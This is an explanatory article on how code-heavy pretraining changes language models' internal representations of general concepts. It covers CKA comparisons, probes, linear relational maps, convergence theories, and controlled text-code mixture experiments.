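# How domain-specialized pretraining shapes internal representations of general concepts

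## Specialized training, internal representations and how they are measured

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Most well-known models learn from a broad mixture of web pages, books, encyclopaedia articles and computer code. A domain-specialized model takes most of its training data, or most of the data in an added stage of training, from a single field such as programming, mathematics or medicine. Companies build these models because they tend to do better in their field than general models of the same size. Users can also prompt a code model about general concepts, meaning concepts outside its field, such as fear, truth or the capital of France. The model may represent these concepts differently from a general model, or hardly at all. The more it differs, the less researchers can learn about language models in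 general from experiments on it.

### Two routes to a specialized model

Training starts with a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks). At every position the model gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really comes next becomes more probable. Chen et al. (2025), in *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge*, write the quantity that training minimizes as

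$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\log p_\theta\big(x_k^{(i)} \mid x_{<k}^{(i)}\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_k^{(i)}$ for the $k$-th token of document $i$, and $x_{<k}^{(i)}$ for the tokens before it. The formula is the same for code and for poetry. What changes in a specialized model is the training mixture, meaning the share of each kind of text in that sum, and a concept leaves its mark on the weights only so far as it helps to predict the tokens that are there. Older models of the BERT type fill in masked tokens in the middle of a passage instead of predicting the next one, but the same holds for them.

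Developers can train a model from scratch on domain text, starting with random weights, or they can continue training an existing general model on that text, which is called continued pretraining. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) compares the two methods using the same architectures, objectives and optimization algorithms, so that only the starting weights differ. The starting weights matter a good deal for general concepts, because a model trained from scratch learned whatever it encodes about fear from the domain text, whereas a model given continued pretraining may have kept it from its general training.

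Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025), in *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, trained BERT from scratch and also continued the pretraining of general BERT, using seven small corpora that ranged from 56,000 words of short questions to 100 million words of user comments. General BERT had learned from 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. On tasks from the same domain as the corpus, training from scratch mostly gave representations about as good as general BERT's, and continued pretraining gave the largest gains. On tasks outside the domain, where general concepts fall by definition, an added corpus sometimes helped and sometimes did harm. The benefit tended to be larger when more of the task's word sequences also occurred in the corpus (a rank correlation of about 0.74 over all tasks).

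Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of code models from Alibaba, is a well-documented case of continued pretraining, and researchers have also used it to study introspection in language models. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang et al., 2024) describes how training started from the general Qwen2.5 models, which had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens, and continued for about 5.5 trillion more. About 5.2 trillion of these came from single files, and the other 300 billion or so came from whole code repositories, in sequences of up to 32,768 tokens. The models learned both to predict the next token and to fill in a missing middle part of a file. The training mixture was 70% code, 20% text and 10% mathematics.

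Ordinary text made up 20% of Qwen2.5-Coder's 5.2 trillion training tokens. That is about a trillion tokens, half of what Llama 2, an earlier general model from Meta, had for its entire pretraining. The text came from Qwen2.5's pretraining corpus, minus the code, so Qwen2.5-Coder kept learning from the same kind of text that Qwen2.5 had learned its general concepts from. Hui and colleagues also tried other mixtures on the version with 7 billion parameters (weights). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, it scored 42.8 when trained only on code, 56.8 with 85% code, and 62.9 with the final mixture. Training only on code gave a slightly higher score on common coding tests, 49.8 against 48.3 for the final mixture.

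Mixing old data with new is a standard remedy for the loss of earlier abilities during continued pretraining. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes how including a small share of the original data and raising the learning rate again kept the loss close to negligible in models of 405 million and 10 billion parameters. Another survey, *Beyond Static Models* (2026), proposes that continued exposure to old text prevents updates for the new text from freely overwriting the geometry the model learned before, but it does not measure this mechanism. For very small models, of 70 and 160 million parameters, *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) found that keeping general data in the mixture worked better than switching to pure code or pure mathematics, both within the domain and on general web text. A released code model is therefore often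 a general model trained on a lot of extra code, so even if Qwen2.5-Coder encodes some general concept well, a model trained on code alone might not.

### What researchers measure inside a model

These models process text in layers. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B has 28, and each one produces a vector of 3,584 numbers for every input token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. If the input is *The capital of France is*, the hidden state at *is* starts out representing little more than the word itself. By the last layer, it has to contain enough information about Paris for *Paris* to be the most probable next token.

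*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews findings that individual neurons respond to several kinds of input. Much of the work therefore looks at directions, which are weighted combinations of many numbers in the hidden-state vector. A concept has a linear representation if a direction captures it. To look for one, a researcher can subtract the average hidden state over calm sentences from the average over fearful ones. If the resulting direction also separates fearful from calm sentences that were not used to compute it, fear has a linear representation at that layer. For a relation such as country and capital, the counterpart of a direction is a single linear map that turns the hidden state for *France* into something close to the one for *Paris*, and does the same for *Japan* and *Tokyo*.

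A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states to test whether they carry some piece of information. To find out whether a code model represents fear, a researcher could label 500 sentences for fear, train the probe on the hidden states from 400 of them, and test it on the other 100. High accuracy would show that the hidden states carry this information, but not that the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues note that probes detect correlations, not causal variables. Steering vectors give more direct evidence of causation because they change the hidden states. If a researcher adds a direction associated with fear while the model continues *She opened the door and*, and the continuation turns anxious, that direction affects the output.

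Both tools need a concept that the researcher has named in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For *Paris* these might be a feature for capitals, one for France and one for proper names. (A crosscoder does the same for two models at once, to find out which features they share.)

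A circuit is the set of model components that together carry out one computation. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. The network had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which turns numbers into waves, instead of adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

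### Comparing two models with one score

Coordinate 17 of one model's hidden state has no particular relation to coordinate 17 of another's, so a researcher cannot simply subtract one vector from the other. What can be compared is the feature geometry: which inputs lie close together in each model and which lie far apart. The most common score for this is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. Feed the same $n$ inputs to both models. Let $X$ be the table of hidden states from one model, with a row for each input, and $Y$ the table from the other, and subtract from each column its mean. Then

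$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives the plainest reading of it: write down for each model how similar every pair of inputs is, centre the two tables, and take the cosine of the angle between them.

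For example, suppose each hidden state is a single number. For the inputs *fear*, *terror* and *loop*, one model's hidden states are 1, 1 and −2, and another's are 10, 10 and −20. Both models give the two emotions the same value and the programming term a different one, and their CKA is 1. A third model's hidden states are −2, 1 and 1, which groups *terror* with *loop*. Its CKA with either of the other models is 0.25.

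Rotating all hidden states or multiplying them by a constant does not change the score. Stretching some directions more than others does, and Kornblith and colleagues intended this. They proved that if a score is unchanged by every invertible linear transformation, it gives the same result for all representations that have at least as many independent directions as there are inputs. Representations usually meet this condition when there are 200 inputs and thousands of coordinates.

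What counts as a high CKA score depends on the set-up. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a CKA of 0.976 between two unrelated sets of 200 random vectors with 8,192 coordinates each. Random vectors in that many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so each set's table of similarities contains little besides each vector's similarity to itself, and those entries match across the two tables. A debiased version of CKA, which leaves out these self-similarities, gave 0.001. Real models still scored high on the debiased version. Seven pretrained models with no common descent averaged 0.69, and the same architectures with random weights averaged 0.46.

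Such baselines are needed to interpret the result for Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on 500 billion more tokens. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses CKA to detect whether one model descends from another. On 200 items from TruthfulQA, which contains general questions that invite common misconceptions, it reports a CKA of 0.995 between Llama 2 and Code Llama at layer 18. Tang and colleagues got the same figure with the same uncorrected formula. In their tests with that formula, unrelated models averaged 0.72, and general models averaged 0.84 with their own instruction-tuned versions. *REEF* had reported a much lower average of 0.24 for unrelated models, but Tang and colleagues, using a newer set of models, found a far smaller gap between related and unrelated models. By this measure, half a trillion tokens of specialized training hardly changed Code Llama's hidden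 states on general questions. The measure is coarse, though, because distances between inputs depend mostly on the few directions in which hidden states vary most. A concept that lies along a minor direction could therefore shift or vanish with little effect on the score.

### Is the concept there, in what form, and does the model use it?

A code model may handle a general concept worse than its parent for several reasons. It may no longer encode the concept, or it may encode it in another form, such as along a different direction. It may also encode the concept as before but use it differently when producing output. A task score does not distinguish between these three possibilities, and the evidence on specialized models differs for each.

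Suppose a general model correctly answers 90 of 100 multiple-choice questions about capital cities, and its code-trained descendant correctly answers 60. The descendant's score could have any of three causes, which probes can help distinguish. A researcher could train a new probe to identify the correct capital from the descendant's hidden states. If it does no better than chance, the information is probably gone, or at least a simple probe can't recover it. If the new probe works but a probe trained on the general model fails on the descendant, the information is present in a different form. If both probes work on the descendant, the form is largely unchanged and the problem arises between the hidden state and the answer letter. Locating it would then require steering or a search for the circuit involved.

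A model's test score can fall for reasons other than a change in what it encodes. *IKnow* (Zhang, Mai and Flek, 2025) starts from the known problem that ordinary continued pretraining of an instruction-tuned model damages both its ability to follow instructions and its semantic representations. A model that no longer follows a test's instructions will fail questions regardless of what it encodes. *Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) cites evidence that minor choices of tokenization and answer format can change a model's accuracy on multiple-choice tests, and even the ranking of models. The 20-point MMLU gap between pure code and the final mixture in Qwen2.5-Coder's development could therefore reflect differences in what the models encode, how well they follow instructions, or how they handle the test format. Nor does an unchanged score show that the representations are unchanged,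 since two networks can get every sum in clock arithmetic right, one by carrying and the other by using waves.

A more direct test comes from the REEF experiments, in which Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on layer 18 of Llama 2 to tell truthful answers from false ones. The classifier was right about 80% of the time when applied unchanged to models that others had fine-tuned from Llama 2, but only about 50% of the time, which is chance, on unrelated models such as Mistral. The 80% accuracy is evidence that the fine-tuned models still encode truthfulness in much the same form. The chance result doesn't show that Mistral fails to encode it, because a separately trained model has its own coordinates. Only a classifier trained on Mistral's own hidden states could test that. Neither result shows whether a model uses the information it encodes, and the experiments offer only a hint about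 this. The similarity of Code Llama's outputs to Llama 2's was 0.78, compared with 0.9999 for Vicuna, a chat model also derived from Llama 2, even though both models' hidden states kept a CKA above 0.99. Outputs can evidently change a lot while the CKA of the hidden states barely changes.

### What else differs between released models

Even a clear difference between a code model and a general model may not come from training on code. The ideal comparison uses a matched pair, two models that differ only in their specialized training, but released models are rarely matched this way.

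Post-training, in which developers use example instructions and preferences to turn a text predictor into an assistant, is the most troublesome confound. For Qwen2.5-Coder, Hui and colleagues removed most of the instruction samples that contained no code, because too many of them hurt code generation. The instruct versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder therefore differ in both pretraining and post-training. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) compares these two models at 32 billion parameters, testing how well a readout from selected attention heads (components that move information between tokens) recovers the model's next sub-goal in a programming task. The readout works better in the coder model at an early position, and the gap shrinks later on. This comparison cannot show whether the pretraining or the code-heavy post-training produced the gap.

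Post-training also has too large an effect to ignore. In the debiased scores of Tang and colleagues, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B was slightly closer to an unrelated model, Qwen2.5-7B (0.685), than to its own instruct version (0.674). *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measures how far the distances among hidden states depart from those in a tree. Instruction tuning lowered this measure for Qwen2.5-7B in every domain tested, and Qwen2.5-7B-Coder-Instruct scored closer to the Llama models than to the Qwen2.5 base model. A researcher comparing that coder model with the base model could therefore attribute to code training a shift that instruction tuning alone can cause.

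Differences in token count are harder to control for. Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on 5.5 trillion more tokens than its parent, and any additional training might sharpen or rearrange a representation. Its training also added the fill-in-the-middle task. The tokenizer matters less within this family, since the coder models inherit Qwen2.5's vocabulary and add only a few special markers, but it can matter a lot elsewhere. Chinese-Llama-2, whose developers enlarged the vocabulary, had lower output similarity to Llama 2 after 13 billion tokens (0.70) than Code Llama had after 500 billion. *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Fine-Tuning in Code-Related Tasks* (2026) uses CodeLlama as a second subject because it differs from Qwen2.5-Coder in architecture, tokenizer and pretraining corpus. Comparing such different models helps test whether a result is general, but makes its cause hard to identify.

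In the Qwen2.5 family, the cleanest comparison of a generalist with a specialist is between the base checkpoints of Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder, which have had no post-training. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) uses this pair at three sizes. Separating the effect of code from the effect of longer training would require a third model, Qwen2.5 trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, but the Qwen2.5-Coder report doesn't describe one.

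## What theory predicts when the training data change

Two lines of theory make partly conflicting predictions about general concepts in a code-heavy model. According to the first, a concept gets a clean linear form if the training data mention it often enough, so a model trained mostly on code should have such a form for fewer general concepts. According to the second, capable models approach the same representation whatever data they start from, so even a large share of code should make little difference. Neither theory was developed to explain code models, so applying them to one takes some extrapolation.

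### Frequency and linear form

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues) uses a simple mathematical model of next-token prediction to show that the training objective and the built-in tendencies of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, together promote linear representations. Yet trained models represent some relations far more linearly than others. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear map for each of 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published training data. The map from countries to capitals reproduced the model's own answer 87.5% of the time, while the map from people to their fathers did so 7.5% of the time.

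Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the cause of such differences in the training data. They took 25 factual relations, such as a country's capital or a person's mother, with 10,488 distinct subjects and objects. For each relation they fitted a linear relational embedding, a method that Hernandez and colleagues had applied to language models in 2024. The model itself computes some complicated function $f$ from the hidden state $s$ at the subject (*France*) to the output state $o$ from which it predicts the object (*Paris*). The embedding approximates this function by

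$$o \approx \beta W s + b, \qquad W=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i, \qquad b=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(s_i)-J_i s_i\big)$$

Here $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the hidden states of a few example subjects, eight in this study. $J_i$ is the Jacobian at $s_i$, a table of how much each number in the output changes with a small change in each number in the input. If hidden states were single numbers, $W$ would be the slope of a straight line and $b$ its intercept. The averaged slope tends to be too shallow, and the factor $\beta$, which Merullo and colleagues set separately for each relation, corrects for that.

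One way to score the result is faithfulness, the share of subjects for which the formula yields the same next token as the model. Merullo and colleagues preferred causality, the share of edits to the hidden state that change the model's prediction as intended. For example, they edited the hidden state for *Miles Davis* to make the model predict the guitar as his instrument instead of the trumpet. Early in training, a model often predicts the same token for everything, which can inflate faithfulness. Causality, like steering, also tests whether the hidden state affects the output.

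Merullo and colleagues ran this on two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and on GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion. Because the text an OLMo model had read by any point in training can be reconstructed exactly, they could count how often a relation's subjects and objects had occurred in the same training sequence by each of eight checkpoints, from 41 billion tokens to about 2 trillion. This co-occurrence count had a correlation of 0.82 with causality, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 for that of the objects alone.

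Relations had a causality of more than 0.9 when their average co-occurrence count was above 1,097 for GPT-J, 1,998 for OLMo-7B and 4,447 for OLMo-1B. (The paper's abstract swaps the figures for the two larger models, giving about 1,000 for OLMo-7B and 2,000 for GPT-J.) The thresholds were lower for the larger models, though three models are too few to establish an effect of size. It made no difference when in training a relation passed the threshold. Relations with enough co-occurrences in the first 41 billion tokens were very likely to have a good linear map by then.

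A model may still know a relation that falls below the threshold. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given five examples, but causality for that relation was only 44%. A star and its constellation appeared together about 21 times on average in the whole corpus. The model evidently encodes many of these facts in a form that a single linear map does not capture. A code model with the same profile would answer most questions about constellations correctly, but a researcher who tried to steer it with a linear map would get poor results.

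### Diluting a corpus with code

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer replaces a random 70% of a general-text corpus with an equal amount of code that never mentions the facts in question. A relation that averaged 3,000 co-occurrences would then average 900. This is below the OLMo-7B threshold on either version of the figure, so a similar model trained from scratch on the new corpus might no longer have a clean linear map for that relation. A relation that averaged 50,000 would still average 15,000 and should be unaffected. On this account, replacing general text with code would remove the linear form of rarer general facts first.

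The thresholds are absolute counts, not shares of the corpus, so adding code while keeping all the text leaves every count unchanged, even if the corpus becomes 70% code. Qwen2.5-Coder's training data include roughly a trillion tokens of ordinary text, half of OLMo-7B's total training tokens. If we assume, very crudely, that this text mentions facts at the same rate as OLMo's corpus, a model trained from scratch on the Qwen2.5-Coder mixture would see each fact half as many times as OLMo-7B did. Only relations whose counts in OLMo's corpus are between one and two times the threshold would then drop below it, which is a much smaller loss than "70% code" suggests.

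It is unclear how far this extends beyond facts. Merullo and colleagues left out non-factual relations because there is no good way to count them. Language models associate pilots with men, for example, but *pilot* does not map to the word *man* the way *France* maps to *Paris*. Concepts such as fear and truth raise the same difficulty. A direction for truth can arise because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so distinguishing true from false helps predict later tokens. The relevant count would then be the number of passages where that distinction helps prediction, which can't be found by searching for the word *truth*.

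A later check by Rohweder and colleagues also suggests that frequency is less decisive. In OLMo-3-7B, how well a relation's linear map worked had a correlation of only 0.46 with co-occurrence and 0.57 with the frequency of the object. These results are not directly comparable with the earlier study's, because Rohweder and colleagues scored faithfulness instead of causality, used rank correlations, and counted a co-occurrence whenever both names appeared in the same document, a looser criterion than the same training sequence. They found a better predictor by putting each subject into a neutral prompt, such as "France is known for", and using Jacobians to identify which tokens its hidden state made likely. The higher the model's eventual answer ranked among those tokens, the better the relation's linear map worked (a correlation of 0.74, and between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models). They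 propose that a relation is linear when the subject's hidden state already makes the answer prominent before the prompt names any relation.

An answer's prominence may still depend on its frequency. Rohweder and colleagues also tested 22 countries for which OLMo-3-7B could correctly name both the capital and the largest city. The linear map produced the correct capital for 7 of the 9 countries in the standard dataset but only 5 of the 13 they had added, which are rarer in text. For Ivory Coast and Morocco, it produced Paris. A code model could fail in the same way, giving the right answer in its output while the linear map produces a famous but wrong city.

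### When the exposures have already happened

Continued pretraining changes the prediction. If a general model's training data included a relation's facts 3,000 times and the model then trains on code, the total is still at least 3,000. A threshold on the running total therefore predicts no loss of the relation's linear map. Forgetting could cause such a loss, but Merullo and colleagues did not test for it. They followed each OLMo model through training on a single corpus, so they had no case in which a linear map formed and the relation's facts then disappeared from the data.

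*LMEnt* (2025) comes somewhat closer. It tracks which facts a model learns and forgets during pretraining, and relates this to how often the data mention each fact and when it first appears. The model recalled frequent facts better, and the pattern differed between relations such as country and religion. This suggests that rare facts are more at risk of being forgotten, but the forgetting happened during pretraining without a switch to a new domain.

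The form a relation has in a model before further training may also affect the results of that training. Across 70 relations, *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) found that the more linear a relation was before fine-tuning, the better the model generalized afterward. This held in every model tested, even after controlling for frequency. However, the result is about generalization and does not show whether the linear form itself would survive training on trillions of tokens of code.

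There is less reason to expect forgetting in Qwen2.5-Coder, because its training mixture still included general text. A harder test would be to train a general model further on code alone, then recount the linear maps that still work.

### The argument for convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data, and even on different media such as images and text, approach a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. Training data correspond to the shadows, and under the hypothesis, models recover more and more of the reality that produces them.

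Huh and colleagues give three reasons why networks should converge on similar representations. First, every task a model has to perform rules out some representations. A network that only sorts film reviews by mood needs little more than a direction for mood, but far fewer representations will serve if it must also translate, do sums and answer questions about geography. Second, if there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it and to come close to it in training. Third, deep networks tend towards simple solutions, and larger ones do so more strongly. A large network could fit the same data in many ways, but this bias keeps each one from settling on an elaborate solution of its own.

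They also work out what the shared representation might be in an idealized world. This world is a sequence of separate events, and each medium records every event in its own way, with exactly one record per event and one event per record. A model learns to tell pairs of records that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the best it can do is to choose vectors whose inner product equals the pointwise mutual information of the two records, up to a constant:

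$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

$P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that both records occur within the same time window, and $P(x_a)$ and $P(x_b)$ are their individual probabilities. Because records and events match one to one, these probabilities are the same for photographs as for sentences, so a model trained on either learns the same similarities between events.

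The formula also shows how training on code could produce different representations. Suppose that *dark* and *fear* occur together in novels four times as often as expected by chance. Their mutual information is then log 4, or about 1.4. In a code corpus, *dark* mostly appears next to *mode* or *theme*. If it occurs near *fear* no more often than expected by chance, their mutual information is 0, and a model that follows the formula closely will place the two words further apart than one trained on novels.

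In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) raise several objections, including a general form of this one, that the table of mutual information may differ from one training set to another. They also doubt that hidden states with a few thousand numbers can reproduce a table of co-occurrences among billions of items. The derivation concerns models that learn by matching pairs, so it is less clear how far it applies to language models that predict the next token.

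Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation fails if a medium loses information about the events. They suggest that two representations can then agree only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share and by the capacity of each model. They restrict the argument to systems optimized to do well on many tasks, and say that special-purpose systems might not converge, because shortcuts may work better in a narrow field. In their comparison of language and vision models, agreement reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Later tests such as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) find much stronger evidence for agreement in local neighbourhoods than in overall geometry.

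With these restrictions, the hypothesis's prediction depends on the code model's training data. The argument applies to a model trained on 20% general text, because it still has to predict novels, news and encyclopaedia articles, but may not apply to one trained only on code. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading, in which models converge towards a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. This reading fits code models better, because the process that generates source code only partly overlaps with the one that generates novels.

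### Similarity from shared structure in the data

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (October 2026) model that overlap explicitly in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, which tries to explain why a sentence and its translation have similar hidden states in a language model. They assume that data have a hidden hierarchy, and that all languages share its upper, abstract levels but differ in the lower ones, such as vocabulary and local grammar.

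Doshi and colleagues built artificial languages in which every sentence starts as a single symbol. Rules replace each symbol with two others, so four rounds of expansion produce a sentence of 16 tokens. Each level has 16 possible symbols, and each symbol has four possible expansions. Two languages share the rules for the upper levels but have their own rules and symbols for the lowest one, two or three levels. To produce a translation pair, the researchers generated the shared upper levels once and then completed the sentence separately in each language.

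Belief propagation is known to be the best method of predicting the next token in such data. It works upwards from the tokens seen so far to the probable symbols at each higher level, then back down to the next token. Doshi and colleagues assume that successive layers of a network carry out successive steps of this method and encode the results linearly. Under this assumption, the early and late layers represent symbols that belong to one language, while the middle layers also represent shared symbols, so the representations of translations should be most similar in the middle layers. Small transformers trained on the artificial languages showed this pattern. So did pairs of transformers in which each was trained on only one of the two languages, which means that two models can develop similar representations without sharing any training text.

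The theory also predicts weaker similarity when the languages share fewer levels or when training data are scarce. Scarce data weaken similarity because networks learn the rules from the bottom up, and a network that has not yet reached the shared levels has nothing in common with its counterpart. When one language made up a smaller fraction of a fixed amount of training data, similarity fell steadily.

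One can extend this to code by treating code and prose as two languages in a mixture. This is an extrapolation, because the artificial languages have a rigid structure and complete translations, while most prose has no translation into code. A function that sorts a list and a paragraph that describes it plausibly share some upper levels. Fear probably has no counterpart in code, so a model would have to learn it almost entirely from the remaining prose. If there is too little prose, abstract structure should degrade before vocabulary and grammar, because learning is bottom-up. The theory doesn't establish whether a trillion tokens would be enough.

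Doshi and colleagues also distinguish similarity from what they call alignment. Two languages are similar in a model if the same sentences lie close together in both. They are aligned if the model encodes the shared content along the same directions, so that a probe trained on one language works on the other. In their experiments, languages became aligned only when the training data included sentences that mixed them. Without such sentences, more data made the languages more similar but never aligned them. The amount of training data needed for alignment was inversely proportional to the rate of mixing, so half as much mixing required twice as many sentences. Real code is mixed with prose in comments and documentation, which might help a probe trained on prose work on code in the same model. The theory gives reason to expect similar distances in two separately trained models, but no reason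 to expect a steering vector from one to work in the other. There is more reason to expect this in a matched pair, because the descendant starts with its parent's directions.

### Where the two expectations meet

Bangachev and colleagues connect frequency and convergence directly. They describe a model's vector for an input $X$ as

$$f(X) = A\,\big(Z(X)\odot M(X)\big) + \eta$$

$Z(X)$ is a list of zeros and ones that records which attributes $X$ has, for example that Paris is a city and is in France. It is the same for every model. $M(X)$ gives each attribute's weight, $A$ holds each attribute's direction, $\eta$ is noise, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. $M(X)$, $A$ and $\eta$ can all vary with the training. Specialized training can therefore change the attributes' directions and weights, or make the representation noisier, without changing the list of attributes.

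They expected the noise to shrink as a word becomes more common, and tested this by comparing language models with text-embedding models on English words. They took the words in groups of 500, from common to rare, and measured how far two models agreed on each word's ten nearest neighbours. Agreement fell steadily, roughly in line with $1/\sqrt{\text{frequency}}$, which is how the error of an average behaves as the sample gets smaller. The trend remained when they used only single-token words or only one part of speech. On this view, models converge first on what appears often in all their training data.

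If the same rule holds for the counts in a model's own training data, replacing 70% of a corpus with code multiplies the noise for every general word by $\sqrt{1/0.3}$, or about 1.8. This hardly matters for common words, which start with very little noise, but rare words may become unrecognizable. Rare words are also affected most in the dilution example, but here the loss is gradual, with no threshold at which a concept drops out.

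The two expectations can both hold for one model because they concern different measurements. An overall similarity score can stay high while the linear map for constellations fails. Two models can also both have a causality above 0.9 for capitals even though their matrices $W$ are quite different.

The exposure and convergence accounts lead to different predictions about concepts that are rare in the training data of a very capable code model. If linearity depends on exposure, a linear map should remain a poor fit for a relation that the corpus mentions 900 times, however good the model becomes at programming. If capability drives convergence, a larger model trained on the same corpus should represent the relation more as general models do. Both factors may matter, since Merullo and colleagues found that OLMo-7B needed less than half the exposure of OLMo-1B. The predictions also differ when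 a developer adds code and keeps all the general text. Co-occurrence counts for general facts then stay the same, so under the exposure account their linear maps should too. Under the argument from many tasks, the model should shift towards the shared representation because the code adds further tasks. To tell the two accounts apart, an experiment would have to control how much general text each model is trained on, vary model size separately, and report results for rare and common concepts instead of a single average.

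## Models trained from scratch on controlled mixtures

In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) trained language models of about 374 million parameters from random weights, varying only how much text and code each one received. The text came from C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages, and the code from public GitHub repositories. For every mixture, they trained five models with different random seeds. If models trained on different mixtures differ more than models trained on the same mixture with different seeds, the data must be the cause. Comparisons of released models cannot establish this as firmly.

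### Replacing text with code, or adding code to it

Petty and colleagues used two designs. In the competitive design the total stays at 132 billion tokens, and code replaces text in shares from 0 to 90%. At 50% code a model receives 66 billion tokens of text, and at 90% only about 13 billion. In the additive design the text stays at 132 billion tokens and the code comes on top, so that for a code share $m$

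$$N_{\text{total}} = \frac{N_{\text{text}}}{1-m}$$

A share of 20% then means 165 billion tokens in all. The highest share in this design, 50%, means 264 billion.

If models in the competitive design name fewer capitals correctly as the share of code rises, the code may have interfered with what they learned about geography, or they may have had too little text to learn it from. The competitive design can't separate these explanations, because each added token of code replaces a token of text. In the additive design, all models receive the same amount of text, so a drop in accuracy can't be due to having less of it.

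Adding code to a model's text data also lengthens its training, which could itself raise accuracy. Petty and colleagues therefore trained language-only models on as many tokens as each additive mixture contained. If accuracy rises when they add code but not when they add the same amount of text, the gain comes from the code rather than the extra training.

### Gains and losses in behaviour

For each task, Petty and colleagues fitted a straight line to accuracy as a function of the code share. The table gives the slopes as the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from 0 to 100% code. The additive mixtures stop at 50% code, so the largest change in that design is about half the slope.

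| Task | Competitive design | Additive design |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence to formal expression, new structures (COGS-vf) | +14.7 | +16.5 |
| One-digit arithmetic | +6.2 | +17.2 |
| Five-digit arithmetic | +12.1 | +39.7 |
| Active sentence to passive | −41.6 | −26.3 |
| Common Morpheme | −9.3 | −4.9 |
| General Knowledge | −8.4 | −9.7 |
| Fantasy Reasoning | −4.7 | −6.2 |
| Implicatures | −1.3 | +0.6 |

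In COGS-vf, a model must turn an English sentence into a formal expression that lists who did what to what. The hard part of the test puts a familiar phrase in a new position, such as "on the mat" after the subject when it only followed the object in training. Accuracy on this part was below 20% without code and rose with more code in both designs. When extra text replaced the extra code, accuracy fell slightly (a slope of −4.8), so longer training does not explain the gain.

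Petty and colleagues also checked whether code had merely taught the models to close brackets. In most conditions, the proportion of outputs with balanced brackets hardly depended on the code share. It did rise with the code share on the hard part of COGS-vf in the additive design, but with a slope of only 4.9 points, compared with 16.5 for accuracy. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from assigning words to the right roles.

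The arithmetic gains grow with the number of digits. In the competitive design, accuracy peaks at 40 to 50% code and then tends to fall, perhaps because a model trained on very little text cannot handle the English in the questions. The arithmetic regressions have no language-only control, so part of the large additive gain may come from longer training.

The losses are in tasks that depend on language or on facts about the world. The largest is in turning active sentences into passive ones, a test of syntax. The language-only models also got worse at this task with longer training (a slope of −19.3), so the additive slope of −26.3 exaggerates the harm from code. Even so, at a code share of 50%, the fitted lines give about 64% accuracy for the mixed models and 82% for language-only models trained on the same number of tokens.

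Common Morpheme tests morphology by having a model identify the meaning shared by words such as *pyre* and *pyrotechnics*. Accuracy fell in both designs, twice as steeply when code replaced text. The paper also lists Implicatures, which tests whether a model can tell if an indirect reply means yes or no, among the tasks that code harms in both settings, but its additive slope is positive, though practically zero.

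Petty and colleagues picked these tasks as clear cases from BigBench, a collection of 204 tests. Across all the multiple-choice tasks in the competitive design, code made the slopes vary more than chance would (p = 0.0002) and raised the upper quartile (p = 0.006), so it clearly helped some tasks. The average slope did not differ significantly from chance (p = 0.10), so the evidence that code helped the typical task is weak.

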